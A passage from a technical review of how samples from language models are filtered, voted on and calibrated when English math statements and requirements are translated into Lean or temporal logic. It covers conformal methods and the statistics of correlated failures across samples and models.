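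Poiroux and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the filter, using the other half of the data. A random GPT-4o candidate was correct 25.7% of the time. Majority voting alone raised this by 3.8 points to 29.5%, and the filter alone raised it by 17.5 points to 43.2%. Adding voting after the filter raised accuracy by another 2.2 points, to 45.4%. Without the filter, voting and Self-BLEU generally did little or no better than the greedy output.

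The filter matters so much because these models were bad at writing valid Lean. GPT-4o's greedy output passed the type checker on only 42.9% of the test problems. With 50 attempts, at least one candidate passed on 70.1%, and a random passing candidate was right on about three in five of those problems. Llemma-34B had a passing candidate on 84.2% of the problems, but a random one was right less than a quarter of the time. Agreement has more room to improve on a random choice when a weak model produces many valid but wrong statements, provided that the model gets the meaning right often enough.

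Poiroux and colleagues found that grouping by proved equivalence did no better than the two rules that only compare text, and it was much slower. One likely reason is that BEq+ misses some equivalences and so splits the correct statements into separate groups. Another is that the cleaning already removes some superficial differences, so matching identical strings finds much of the agreement.

In the Isabelle experiments, a prover can't show that a malformed statement is equivalent to anything, so a malformed candidate is always alone in its class and loses whenever two valid candidates agree. Scoring by class size therefore filters out some malformed statements. Li and colleagues did not compare it with filtering alone, and some of GPT-4's gains of 4.5 and 8.2 points probably come from avoiding malformed statements.

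With the filter and Self-BLEU, GPT-4o's accuracy kept rising with more samples, from 25.7% with one to 34.4% with five, 38.8% with twenty and 44.8% with fifty. Poiroux and colleagues also drew up to 1,000 samples per problem from two small models and graded them automatically with BEq+. The share of problems with at least one correct sample was 4.11% with one sample (pass@1) and 40.54% with 1,000 (pass@1000). With 50 samples, Llemma-7B's selected statements scored 11.5% on BEq+. Accuracy after selection also improved with more samples, but Poiroux and colleagues conclude that identifying the correct candidate is the main bottleneck.

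I would not fully trust the 40.54% figure. BEq+ rejects some correct statements, which lowers the figure, but over a thousand attempts it also has many chances to accept a wrong one, which could raise it.

Their results also include an ensemble, which appears to pool candidates from several models. Choosing randomly among its type-checked candidates was correct 33.2% of the time, while Self-BLEU was correct 48.4% of the time, better than GPT-4o alone. Choosing by agreement improved accuracy by 15 points, perhaps because the pool contained many candidates from weaker models, which random choice would often pick.

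Choosing among candidates doesn't make up for information missing from the prompt. Poiroux and colleagues built a second benchmark, RLM25, from 619 statements in six Lean research projects. These projects define their own concepts, which the English sentence alone doesn't define. Given only that sentence, GPT-4o matched the reference on 1.5% of the statements, as judged by BEq+. Adding the earlier part of the file, without the proofs, raised this by 23 points to 24.6%. Taking fifty samples and choosing among them with the filter and Self-BLEU raised it by another 7 points to 31.6%.

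### Since 2025

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how a current model would perform. Newer figures exist, but they measure somewhat different things.

Liu et al. (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, built a system that first retrieves the library definitions a statement depends on and then writes the statement. It scored 18.18% on ProofNet, up from 12.83% for the best earlier method, and 16.86% on Con-NF, a research-level set, up from 4.58%. Their measure, BEq@8, gives credit if any of eight outputs matches the reference, so the system doesn't have to choose one. The 18.18% isn't directly comparable with the 45.1% that GPT-4o got from human graders, because the same GPT-4o outputs scored only 23.4% by BEq+, even against corrected references.

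Newer models still have trouble writing valid Lean. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, on pairs of problems with the same meaning but different wording. The models gave consistent outputs for only 19.1–49.5% of the pairs on ProofNet# and 44.5–55.5% on miniF2F. In most of the inconsistent pairs, at least one output failed to compile. When both compiled, they were mostly equivalent, though BEq+ failed to recognize some equivalent pairs. For example, o4-mini translated "there is an infinite number" of solutions using Lean's notion of an infinite set, and "there exists an infinite number" using a one-to-one map from the natural numbers into the solutions.

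If this holds more widely, the filter will still remove many candidates, but voting will matter less. When all the candidates that compile mean the same thing, they form a single class, so voting can't change the result. In the same experiment, repeating an identical prompt produced identical text every time. Under those settings, getting different candidates requires rewording the problem or raising the temperature.

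Some systems from 2026 check meaning with a judge, a language model that reads the English and the Lean statement together and decides whether they match. *FormalEvolve* (2026), which searches for a diverse set of formalizations, uses CriticLean-Qwen3-14B for this. *MathForm* (2026) describes using the same judging prompt to validate the training data, reward the model during training, and evaluate the results. A judge has an advantage over a vote because it compares each candidate with the English, whereas a vote only compares candidates with each other. But using the same prompt for training and evaluation is risky, because if the judge consistently overlooks some kind of error, the model can learn to make it and the evaluation won't catch it.

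Even the strongest current models are imperfect judges. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, gave eight models pairs of English and Lean statements, with the surrounding definitions, and asked them to match corresponding phrases and mark each match as faithful or not. GPT-6 Astra was the best at locating defects, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 47.8%. For 34.3% of the defective statements, it found every defect. Locating defects is harder than judging a statement as a whole, so models may be more reliable when they only have to accept or reject it.

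Feng and colleagues also give an example from ProofNet's references. An exercise from a linear algebra textbook concerns vector spaces over either the real or the complex numbers, as the book states earlier, but the reference statement covers only the complex case. Experts accepted the reference for one benchmark, and the experts who made a later version corrected it. An automatic comparison with the original reference would have marked a correct statement as wrong.

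## How does voting work when requirements are turned into temporal logic?

Researchers have mostly used agreement among temporal logic translations to decide how far to trust a formula and when to ask a person, whereas work on theorem statements has mainly used it to pick a better candidate. An early tool displayed the result of a vote and left the judgement to the user. Two later systems estimate how reliable a vote is by testing the method on sentences with known translations.

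### Votes on fragments of a sentence

The 2023 tool *nl2spec* prompts the model for a formula and a list of sub-translations, each pairing a fragment of the requirement with a piece of the formula. In one example from the paper by Cosler and colleagues, the requirement is that two grants "do not hold at the same time until it is allowed". The tool returns G((¬(g0 ∧ g1)) U a), and one of its sub-translations pairs "do not hold at the same time" with ¬(g0 ∧ g1).

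The program sends the same prompt several times and counts votes, both for the whole formula and for each sub-translation. It displays the version with the most votes next to a confidence score and offers the others in a drop-down menu. The paper's description of the vote doesn't mention an equivalence check. If the program compares text, equivalent formulas written differently will split the vote. The experiments used three runs at temperature 0.2. Models often write the same text three times at that setting, so a perfect score is probably common and not very informative.

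The user can then add, change or delete sub-translations. The program adds the edited list to the prompt as "given translations" and queries the model again, repeating this until the user accepts the formula. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the program first produced G(a ∧ b), which requires both to hold at all times. Changing the sub-translation of "b holds as well" to "→ b" corrected the formula.

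Cosler and colleagues built a benchmark of 36 sentences about events named a to e by asking five experts for sentences they expected to be hard for a neural translator. A translation counted as correct only if it had the meaning the expert intended, although at least nine of the sentences were ambiguous. Codex, an OpenAI model for code from 2022, got 16 of the 36 right (44.4%), and the open model Bloom got five. Adding four of the benchmark's own sentences to the prompt as worked examples raised Codex's score to 21. But those four stayed in the test, and Codex had mistranslated three of them before, so its gain on the other 32 sentences may be as small as two.

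Editing the sub-translations raised the total to 31 of 36 (86.1%). The researchers made these edits themselves, in at most three rounds per sentence, and they knew which formula they wanted. An engineer who doesn't read LTL would find this harder. For example, for the sentence "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), where X means "at the next moment", but the tool wrote G(a → X X b). To correct this, the user has to notice that X X b refers only to the moment two steps later.

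All the experiments used three runs, with no single run for comparison, so the results can't tell us how much the vote itself contributed.

### One symbol at a time

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, vote on each symbol of a formula instead of on the whole. Their program translates commands for a robot, such as "Pick up the red box and place it in storage". It builds the formula from left to right:

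1. It shows GPT-4o the command, the rules for naming propositions and the formula so far, and asks ten times for the next symbol, which can be an operator, a bracket or a proposition.
2. It discards answers that break the rules, merges propositions that name the same object in different words, and computes the frequency of each remaining answer.
3. It keeps every answer whose frequency reaches a threshold. If only one remains, it adds that answer to the formula and moves on.
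4. If several remain, it puts the same question to a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keeps only the answers that reach the threshold with both models. If there are still several, the user chooses.
5. It stops when the chosen answer is a special end mark.

If no answer reaches the threshold, or if the user is offered only wrong ones, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

In the paper's example of merging, five samples contain two votes for picking up a red box, one for a red package, one for a green bottle and one malformed answer. The program drops the malformed answer and merges "box" with "package" because their embeddings are similar enough, which gives the red box a frequency of 3/4. The program doesn't use a solver, since single symbols are easy to compare. The samples may still be split between two correct answers, because equivalent formulas such as a ∧ b and b ∧ a can begin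 with different symbols.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses any score to build a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability. It needs a calibration set of examples with known answers, for which Sundarsingh and colleagues used 200 commands. For each command, they went through the correct formula symbol by symbol, gave the models all the correct symbols up to that point, and recorded how often each model produced the correct next one. The command's score is 1 − f, where f is the lowest of these frequencies over all steps and both models. A high score means that at some step at least one model rarely produced the correct symbol.

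Suppose the user wants 95% of translations to be right. The program sorts the 200 scores and takes the one in position ⌈201 × 0.95⌉ = 191, called q. The threshold is 1 − q. A new command of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of the 201 possible positions among the calibration scores. With probability at least 191/201, or 95.02%, its score is therefore no higher than q. In that case the correct symbol reaches the threshold at every step with both models, so the program never discards it. In general, if α is the error rate that the user will tolerate,

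P(the formula matches the command) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds provided that the calibration commands and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the user picks the correct symbol whenever it is offered. The second condition is hard to meet because the user has to choose the next symbol of a half-written LTL formula.

The argument doesn't require the ten samples to fail independently. The program only uses the frequencies that correct symbols had on the calibration commands, and doesn't treat a frequency of 0.9 as nine independent pieces of evidence. If samples tend to go wrong together, correct symbols will sometimes be rare, q will be higher, and the program will keep more answers and ask more questions. If ten or more of the 200 commands have a step where the correct symbol never appears, q is 1, the threshold is zero, and the set has to include every possible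 answer. The guarantee would still be true, but useless. For a 99% target, two such commands are enough to cause this.

The guarantee also does not ensure that any particular formula is correct. When all ten samples give the same wrong symbol, the program adds it without consulting DeepSeek or the user. Calibration only limits how often this happens over many commands.

Sundarsingh and colleagues ran ten rounds, each with 200 calibration commands and 20 test commands. In the table, "asked" is the percentage of formulas for which the program asked the user at least one question.

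| Target | Success, two models | Asked, two models | Success, GPT-4o only | Asked, GPT-4o only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 | 94.4 | 0 | 95.3 | 30 |
| 97 | 96.8 | 2.5 | 97.0 | 36 |
| 99 | 99.2 | 4 | 98.2 | 36.5 |

The success rates are close to their targets, and the small shortfalls could be due to chance in a test of this size. (Ten rounds of 20 commands should give averages in steps of half a percentage point, so the researchers may have left out some commands.) Adding the second model removed most of the questions. With GPT-4o only and a 95% target, taking five samples per symbol instead of ten raised the share of formulas that led to a question from 30% to 58%.

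Always taking the most frequent answer, with no threshold and no help, scored 87.4% on a separate test of about 180 commands, compared with 73.2% for *nl2spec* without user edits. Sundarsingh and colleagues, who supplied *nl2spec* with their own rules and examples, caution that the ranking may depend on such details. Most of the models' remaining mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote F(m ∧ p) ∧ G m, which requires the robot to be at the monument from the first moment. The correct formula is F(m ∧ p ∧ G m).

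These commands are fairly uniform. The researchers wrote 1,000, all about moving, carrying and photographing objects, and drew both the calibration and the test commands from them. When they kept this calibration but tested on commands about relaying messages, greeting people and exploring, success fell to 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5% for the three targets. At the 99% target, 15.5% of formulas failed but the program asked a question for only 6%, so at least 9.5% failed without a question.

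A change of user can have the same effect. Sundarsingh and colleagues describe a command in which "while" has two readings, and they labelled one as correct. If the person who labels the calibration examples reads such words differently from the person who later gives the commands, the guarantee no longer applies. In the alarm example, a threshold calibrated by someone who always reads "until" as U does not protect an engineer who means W.

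### Accept or abstain

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that either returns a formula or abstains, without asking the user questions. (This is a different Wang from the one who introduced self-consistency.) The program can be added to any translator because it uses only the English sentence and the formulas. It combines two scores, each higher for more suspicious formulas.

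The vote score comes from five translations sampled at temperature 1.0. If the largest group of equivalent translations has c members, the score is 1 − c/5. The program tests equivalence by rewriting formulas into a standard form, using rules that order arguments and move negations. These rules would probably miss less obvious equivalences, such as the one between (a U b) U a and b U a.

The other score comes from back-translation. GPT-5.2 turns the formula into one English sentence without adding or dropping any condition, as instructed. GPT-5.4 then compares this sentence with the original and gives it four marks from 0 to 100, for logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning. The score is 1 minus the average mark divided by 100. For "if at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)", GPT-5.2's formula was F prop_1 → G ¬prop_2. The back-translation received 92, 96,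 100 and 95, for a score of 0.043. The final score is the average of the vote score and the back-translation score. If four of the five samples had agreed, the vote score would be 0.2 and the final score about 0.12.

The program accepts a formula if its final score is below a threshold, which again comes from sentences with known translations. The quantity it controls is the joint risk, the probability that a formula is both accepted and wrong. With n calibration sentences, the program sets the threshold as high as possible while the number N of wrong formulas it accepts satisfies

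(N + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For 200 sentences and a limit of 10%, N can be at most 19. As with ConformalNL2LTL, the samples don't have to fail independently, because the known translations show how often formulas with a given score are wrong. But the new sentences have to resemble the calibration sentences, and the limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. When Wang and colleagues fixed one threshold for a group of sentences and tested it on more sentences from that group, the joint risk reached 13.7%, above the 10% limit.

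A low joint risk can also hide a high error rate among the accepted formulas, because every abstention counts as a success. The largest experiment used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time intervals to the operators of LTL. GPT-5.2 got 48% of the sentences wrong. With joint risk limited to 10%, the program accepted 34.7% of the formulas and abstained on the rest. If its joint risk reached that limit, about 29% of the accepted formulas were wrong (0.10 / 0.347). That is lower than 48%, but still too high for an engineer to use the formulas unchecked. By the paper's equations, the program could have accepted about 21% of the formulas with an uninformative score and about 62% with a perfect one.

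On LTL, the program often abstained entirely. GPT-5.2 mistranslated 65% of the sentences with one or two propositions and 50% of the longer ones. With one threshold for all sentences and a 10% risk limit, the program abstained every time. With separate thresholds, it still abstained on all the shortest sentences but accepted some of the others, with a joint risk of 7.7% to 9.8%. It abstains completely when even the highest-scoring formulas include too many errors to stay within the limit.

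In the STL results, 77.8% of the translations were wrong when the five samples disagreed, and 37.5% were still wrong when all five agreed. With the vote score alone, the program couldn't guarantee a joint risk below 27%, because about 27% of the calibration sentences had a unanimous wrong answer, which gets the same vote score as a unanimous right one. Back-translation can separate some of these wrong answers from the right ones.

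Wang and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong formula as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would get 0.5. On LTL, the vote got 0.61, back-translation 0.69 and the combination 0.71. The vote was weakest on the shortest sentences (0.56), where nearly all the errors were wrong operators or wrong nesting.

These error rates probably overestimate how often GPT-5.2 misunderstands a sentence. In Newcomb and Ochoa's experiment, where people judged the formulas, the same model was right 83% of the time. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues used has one reference formula per example and some very loose English, and 114 of its sentences appear with conflicting references. In one STL sentence, a condition "has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". GPT-5.2 applied the interval to the whole if-then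 statement, while the reference applied it only to the "then" part. The program rejected GPT-5.2's version, but many readers would accept it. When five samples agree on such a reading, the benchmark records a unanimous error. The translator is also a December 2025 version, and newer models may agree more reliably.

To deal with unfamiliar sentences, the program first compares each sentence's embedding with those of known sentences and abstains if it is too far from its nearest neighbours. The researchers tested this by calibrating on STL sentences of one length and testing on another. Of the six combinations, four exceeded the 10% limit without this filter and one did with it. But sentences with three propositions look much like those with four, so the filter rejected hardly any three-proposition sentences when its threshold came from four-proposition ones, and the joint risk stayed at 15.1%.

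### Right operators, wrong propositions

The benchmarks of Cosler and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use sentences that already contain the names of the propositions, such as "a" or "prop_1". Real requirements use ordinary words, and the system that has to satisfy them has its own list of names. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, call matching the words to these names "grounding". Their example is "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping". Many tools translate this as F(prop_1 ∧ F prop_2), which has the right structure, but a robot can't act on it until something connects "bookbag" to the system's name `backpack` and "shipping" to `loading_dock`.

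English and colleagues measured the two steps separately on VLTL-Bench, a benchmark with three settings. Each setting has four to seven predicates, such as "deliver", and 44 to 175 names of objects, people and places that the predicates can apply to. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of formulas equivalent to the reference when both use placeholders, and the second is the percentage still equivalent with the system's own names.

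| Setting | NL2LTL | NL2TL | Lang2LTL | GinSign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic lights | 43.6 / 38.4 | 98.7 / 60.1 | 100.0 / 73.6 | 100.0 / 98.3 |
| Search and rescue | 41.8 / 35.4 | 95.0 / 54.4 | 100.0 / 59.0 | 100.0 / 93.4 |
| Warehouse | 42.6 / 26.2 | 99.0 / 46.2 | 100.0 / 38.8 | 100.0 / 95.0 |

NL2TL and Lang2LTL, both from 2023, replace phrases with placeholders before translating and get 95–100% of the structures right. NL2LTL prompts GPT-4.1 directly and gets about 42% right. Lang2LTL's drop on the grounded score is the easiest to interpret because Lang2LTL chooses names by comparing embeddings. English and colleagues write that NL2LTL and NL2TL don't attempt grounding and so can't receive a grounded score, but their table gives both systems one, so those two scores need caution.

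The warehouse is the hardest setting because people describe its objects in words that differ from the system's names. When English and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose the objects and places for each phrase, its F1 score was 95.1% for search and rescue but 70.3% for the warehouse. GinSign does better with a small classifier that picks a predicate, rules out names of the wrong type, and chooses among the rest. But it learned these names in training, and its F1 score fell from 94.2% to 66.7% on held-out warehouse names.

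A vote can miss grounding errors in two ways. If the program counts votes on formulas with placeholders, F(prop_1 ∧ F prop_2) can win unanimously even though the samples assign different meanings to prop_2. Counting votes on formulas with names reveals that disagreement, but it doesn't reveal an error the model makes every time, such as mapping "shipping" to `shelf`. The solver can't catch this error either, because it has no information about what the names mean.

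Quansah and Bonnah test structure and grounding together. Each requirement in their data comes with a list of propositions and their meanings, such as q for "obstacle detection active", and the model has to choose the right propositions and operators. The requirements come from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices. This is closer to an engineer's task than what the other benchmarks test. Their system's formulas were equivalent to the references 28% of the time, far below the 95–100% that earlier systems reached with placeholders.

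The low figure may have causes besides grounding. The system builds on Flan-T5-XL, a fairly small model, and one stage of its training rewards formulas that parse, can be satisfied and aren't always true, but doesn't reward matching the reference. A formula about the wrong sensor would therefore earn the full reward. The 28% figure covers structure and propositions together, so we can't tell from it how many failures came from each.

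## What would it mean for samples to fail independently?

ConformalNL2LTL and SCP-NL2TL both use sentences with known translations to learn how far to trust a vote. An engineer without such sentences has only the vote. If nine samples out of ten agree, it is tempting to think that they could hardly all be wrong by chance. That reasoning assumes failure independence, the condition that one candidate's being wrong makes another's being wrong no more likely. For two candidates it says

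P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong).

Whether samples from a language model meet this condition depends on whether the probabilities refer to one requirement or to many.

### One requirement or many

Take a single requirement and keep the model, the prompt and the temperature fixed. The software draws each sample with fresh random numbers, and the model remembers nothing between calls, so the samples are independent in the same way as repeated rolls of one die. If the model gets this requirement wrong with probability θ, two samples are both wrong with probability θ², and k samples with probability θᵏ. (This fails if the model writes all ten versions in one reply, since it can then copy its earlier versions.)

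Suppose we pick a requirement at random from a long document, without knowing how hard it is. If the first sample is wrong, the requirement is probably hard, so the second sample is more likely to be wrong too. The errors are correlated because both samples depend on the difficulty of the same requirement, even though neither sample influences the other.

Studies of generated programs face the same distinction. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) define two programs as failure-independent if the equation above holds for every test input. They measure this by pooling the tests. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, independence predicts F₁F₂/T shared failures, so two programs that each fail 20 of 100 tests should share four. They acknowledge that this prediction assumes all tests are equally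 hard, so they analyse edge cases separately from ordinary tests. Similarly, an excess of shared failures on a benchmark of requirements could mean that the two sources are alike, or only that some requirements are hard for any source.

### The variance of difficulty

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from one specification and a computer takes a majority vote over the outputs. If the programs failed independently, a few mediocre ones would make a very reliable system. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why one shouldn't expect independent failures, even from teams that never communicate.

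Their model has two random choices. Someone picks programs at random from all those that programmers might write, and then an input x from those that the system will meet in use. θ(x) is the proportion of possible programs that fail on x. For our purposes, x is a requirement, and θ(x) is the probability that a sample is unfaithful to it. For a given x, two programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over x gives E[θ²], and since the variance of θ is E[θ²] − E[θ]²,

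P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence predicts and the second is the excess. The excess is a variance, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value on practically every input. Samples therefore fail independently only if all requirements are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin gives tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin gives tails half the time, but both give tails with probability (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26 instead of the 0.25 that independence would predict.

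The excess depends on how much θ varies across requirements, not on how large it is. If a model gets every requirement wrong 40% of the time, its samples fail independently. A model that is wrong half the time on a tenth of requirements, and never on the rest, has an error rate of 5%, but two of its samples both fail 2.5% of the time, ten times as often as if they failed independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example in which a random program fails on 0.58% of inputs and two programs both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected under independence. At temperature zero, θ is close to 0 or 1 for each requirement, so a second sample almost always fails when the first does.

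Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate θ in practice, because it would take many independently written programs for the same task. A language model can easily generate many attempts. If w of n samples are wrong on a requirement, w(w − 1)/(n(n − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of θ², although somebody still has to judge which samples are wrong.

Published pass@k figures can be used to check whether samples fail independently, since 1 − pass@k is the probability that k samples all fail. In Newcomb and Ochoa's experiment, GPT 5.2 had a pass@1 of 0.83. If its samples failed independently, five would all fail about 0.014% of the time (0.17⁵), but they all failed about 7% of the time. The 7% comes from a single requirement, so the size of the excess is very uncertain.

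### Two different sources

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written with different methods. Here the two sources can be two language models, or one model with two prompts. Source A fails on requirement x with probability θ_A(x) and source B with probability θ_B(x). Given x, their failures are again independent, and averaging gives

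P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if requirements that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative.

Suppose that half of the "until" requirements in a document mean U and half mean W. Model A tends to choose U, and is wrong on 10% of the U requirements and 70% of the W requirements. Model B tends to choose W and has the opposite error rates. Each model is wrong 40% of the time, so if their failures were independent across the document, both would fail on 16% of the requirements. If samples are independent only within each kind of requirement, both models fail on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of either kind, so the covariance of their failures is −0.09. Two samples from A both fail 25% of the time.

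Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 human-written programs in 1986, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

The unanimity rule accepts a wrong formalization only if every candidate is wrong, so a lower rate of joint failure helps it. For this kind of system, Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, spreading the versions evenly over the available methods is best. With three models and five samples, that means taking two samples from each of two models and one from the third, rather than three, one and one.

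This result doesn't carry over to majority voting. Suppose that three kinds of requirement each make up 5% of a document. Model A always misreads the first two kinds, model B the last two, and model C the first and third. Each model is wrong on 10% of requirements, and any two are wrong together on 5%. But two models are wrong on each of the three kinds, and if they choose the same wrong reading, the majority is wrong on 15% of requirements, more than any single model. The unanimity rule would accept the other 85% and make no mistakes.

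### Failing together and failing alike

Samples can fail together without misleading a vote, since wrong candidates that all differ lose to two matching correct ones. Wrong candidates can beat the correct class or pass the unanimity rule only if they share an error, meaning that they fall into the same equivalence class.

Eckhardt and Lee counted both kinds of failure the same way. Their system fails whenever a majority of its programs fail, even if the outputs all differ. They were thinking of software such as flight control, where a detected failure is still a failure if nothing else can take over. The difference between the two kinds matters more here, because an engineer translating requirements can set a sentence aside when the samples disagree.

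Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure shared error directly. They pair up answers from two models and divide the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number of pairs with at least one wrong answer. The result is the product of two quantities:

P(both wrong | at least one wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong).

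The first factor concerns whether samples fail together, and the second concerns whether their errors coincide. Two formalizations give the same answer if they belong to the same equivalence class, so computing the second factor requires a solver or prover. Any equivalence that the tool misses makes shared errors look rarer than they are.

Tieman and Markou then subtract the agreement they would expect by chance, which they estimate partly from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. This correction helps show whether two models are unusually alike. The uncorrected figure is more relevant to deciding whether to trust a vote, because a wrong reading that every model tends toward skews the vote just as much.

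### A worked example

Suppose that on 80% of requirements, a sample is right with probability 0.95 and errors are scattered, meaning that no two wrong samples are equivalent. On the other 20%, a sample is right with probability 0.1, gives one particular wrong reading with probability 0.8, and makes a scattered error with probability 0.1. These could be requirements where the author meant W and the model usually writes U.

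A single sample is right with probability

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78.

It is therefore wrong 22% of the time. Three samples are all wrong with probability

0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.0001 + 0.1458 ≈ 14.6%.

Independence would give 0.22³, or about 1.1%. Almost all of the 14.6% comes from the hard requirements.

Three samples can agree in two ways. They are all right with probability 0.8 × 0.95³ + 0.2 × 0.1³ = 0.6861, and they all give the same wrong reading with probability 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1024. When they agree, then, they are wrong with probability

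0.1024 / (0.6861 + 0.1024) ≈ 13%.

If samples failed independently, the figure would be at most 0.22³ / (0.22³ + 0.78³), or about 2.2%. This is an upper bound because three wrong samples might not agree with each other.

More samples make the unanimity rule stricter. In this table, all numbers are percentages.

| Samples | All wrong | All wrong, if independent | All agree | Wrong when all agree |
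| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 14.6 | 1.1 | 78.9 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 0.05 | 68.5 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 0.00003 | 50.0 | 4.3 |

The last column falls only because the model is less consistent on hard requirements (0.8) than on easy ones (0.95). If it gave the wrong reading of hard requirements with probability 0.95, unanimous answers would be wrong about 20% of the time regardless of the number of samples.

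With majority voting, extra samples stop helping almost immediately. As the number of samples grows, each class's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the largest class is the model's most frequent reading. That reading is right on the easy requirements and wrong on the hard ones, so accuracy approaches 80%, only two points better than a single sample. Three samples reach 80.5% (breaking ties at random) and five reach 80.4%. Accuracy declines slightly because a small sample is more likely than a large one to pick the right formula on a hard requirement by luck. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their hypothetical cases, where seven versions were better than any larger number.

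The result depends on the shared error rather than on the joint failures. Suppose all the errors on the hard requirements also scattered, with the 0.8 spread over many different readings. Three samples would still all be wrong 14.6% of the time, and Var(θ) would be unchanged. But a vote over fifty samples would be right about 99% of the time, because two correct samples would usually be enough to win. Real errors probably fall between these two extremes, and we can't tell where from θ alone.

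### What a jury theorem would require

The usual argument for trusting majorities is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet from 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions. There are exactly two options, and every voter picks one. All voters have the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and they vote independently. With an odd number n of voters, the majority is right with probability

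Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

which approaches 1 as n grows. For p = 0.78 this gives 87.6% with three voters, 92.6% with five and 99.8% with twenty-one. Voters don't need to be equally good. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), the limit is still 1 under mild conditions if their average p is above one half.

Under the same assumptions, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a particular majority is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)ᵈ), where q = 1 − p and d is the winning margin in votes. For a given p, only the margin matters, so 8 votes to 6 is no more convincing than 2 to 0. For p = 0.78 and ten unanimous votes, the probability of a wrong majority is about three in a million. In the worked example, that probability is 4.3%.

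The example violates the theorem's assumptions whether we consider all requirements together or each one separately. Across all requirements, the average sample is accurate enough (0.78), but the samples aren't independent. For any one requirement, the samples are independent, but on the hard ones they are right only 10% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two assumptions are generally in tension in this way. Dietrich's *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* suggests assuming independence only for a given decision problem, where the problem includes everything that influences all the voters, and then revising the competence assumption.

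Repeated samples are all influenced by the same English sentence, prompt and model. Dietrich and List make a similar point about juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If the evidence is misleading, adding jurors who see the same evidence doesn't correct it.

So a jury theorem guarantees that a vote over enough samples will find the faithful reading only when that reading is the model's most frequent one. The faithful reading doesn't need a probability above one half; 0.3 is enough if every wrong reading has a probability below 0.3. The guarantee also assumes that the equivalence check groups the candidates correctly. The proportion of requirements whose most frequent reading is faithful limits what voting can achieve, and more samples only bring the vote closer to that limit.

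According to a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), when there are two options, the error of a majority vote among many voters approaches the probability of meeting a case on which each voter is right less than half the time. Correlation therefore doesn't always cap accuracy. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, programs fail on 0.02% of inputs on average, but no input makes more than 10% of them fail. Voting can still make their failure rate as low as desired, but getting it below one in a billion takes seventeen programs instead of the five that independence predicts.

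By contrast, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a model in which any positive correlation leaves some error however large the committee. That model assumes a bell-shaped distribution for the influence that the voters share, which always includes a few cases where most of them are wrong. The average correlation is therefore not enough to tell whether a larger committee can eliminate error. That depends on whether there are requirements for which the language model's most likely reading is wrong.

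Sampling a second model can raise the ceiling, but only if that model prefers the right reading strongly enough. In a vote with equal numbers of samples from each model, a reading's share approaches its average probability under the two models. For a hard requirement in the worked example, the first model gives the right reading with probability 0.1 and the wrong one with probability 0.8. If the second model gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.05, the right reading wins by 0.5 to 0.425. If it gives them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, the wrong reading wins by 0.45 to 0.35, although the second model would get the requirement right in a vote of its own.

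## Do different models make different mistakes?

Different models share fewer mistakes than repeated samples from one model do, but far more than they would if they failed independently. Most of the evidence comes from programs and multiple-choice questions. The closest evidence on formalizations comes from Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), an Amazon service that compares chatbot answers with a company's written policy. It approves an answer only if several translations of that answer into logic agree.

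### Three translations of one answer

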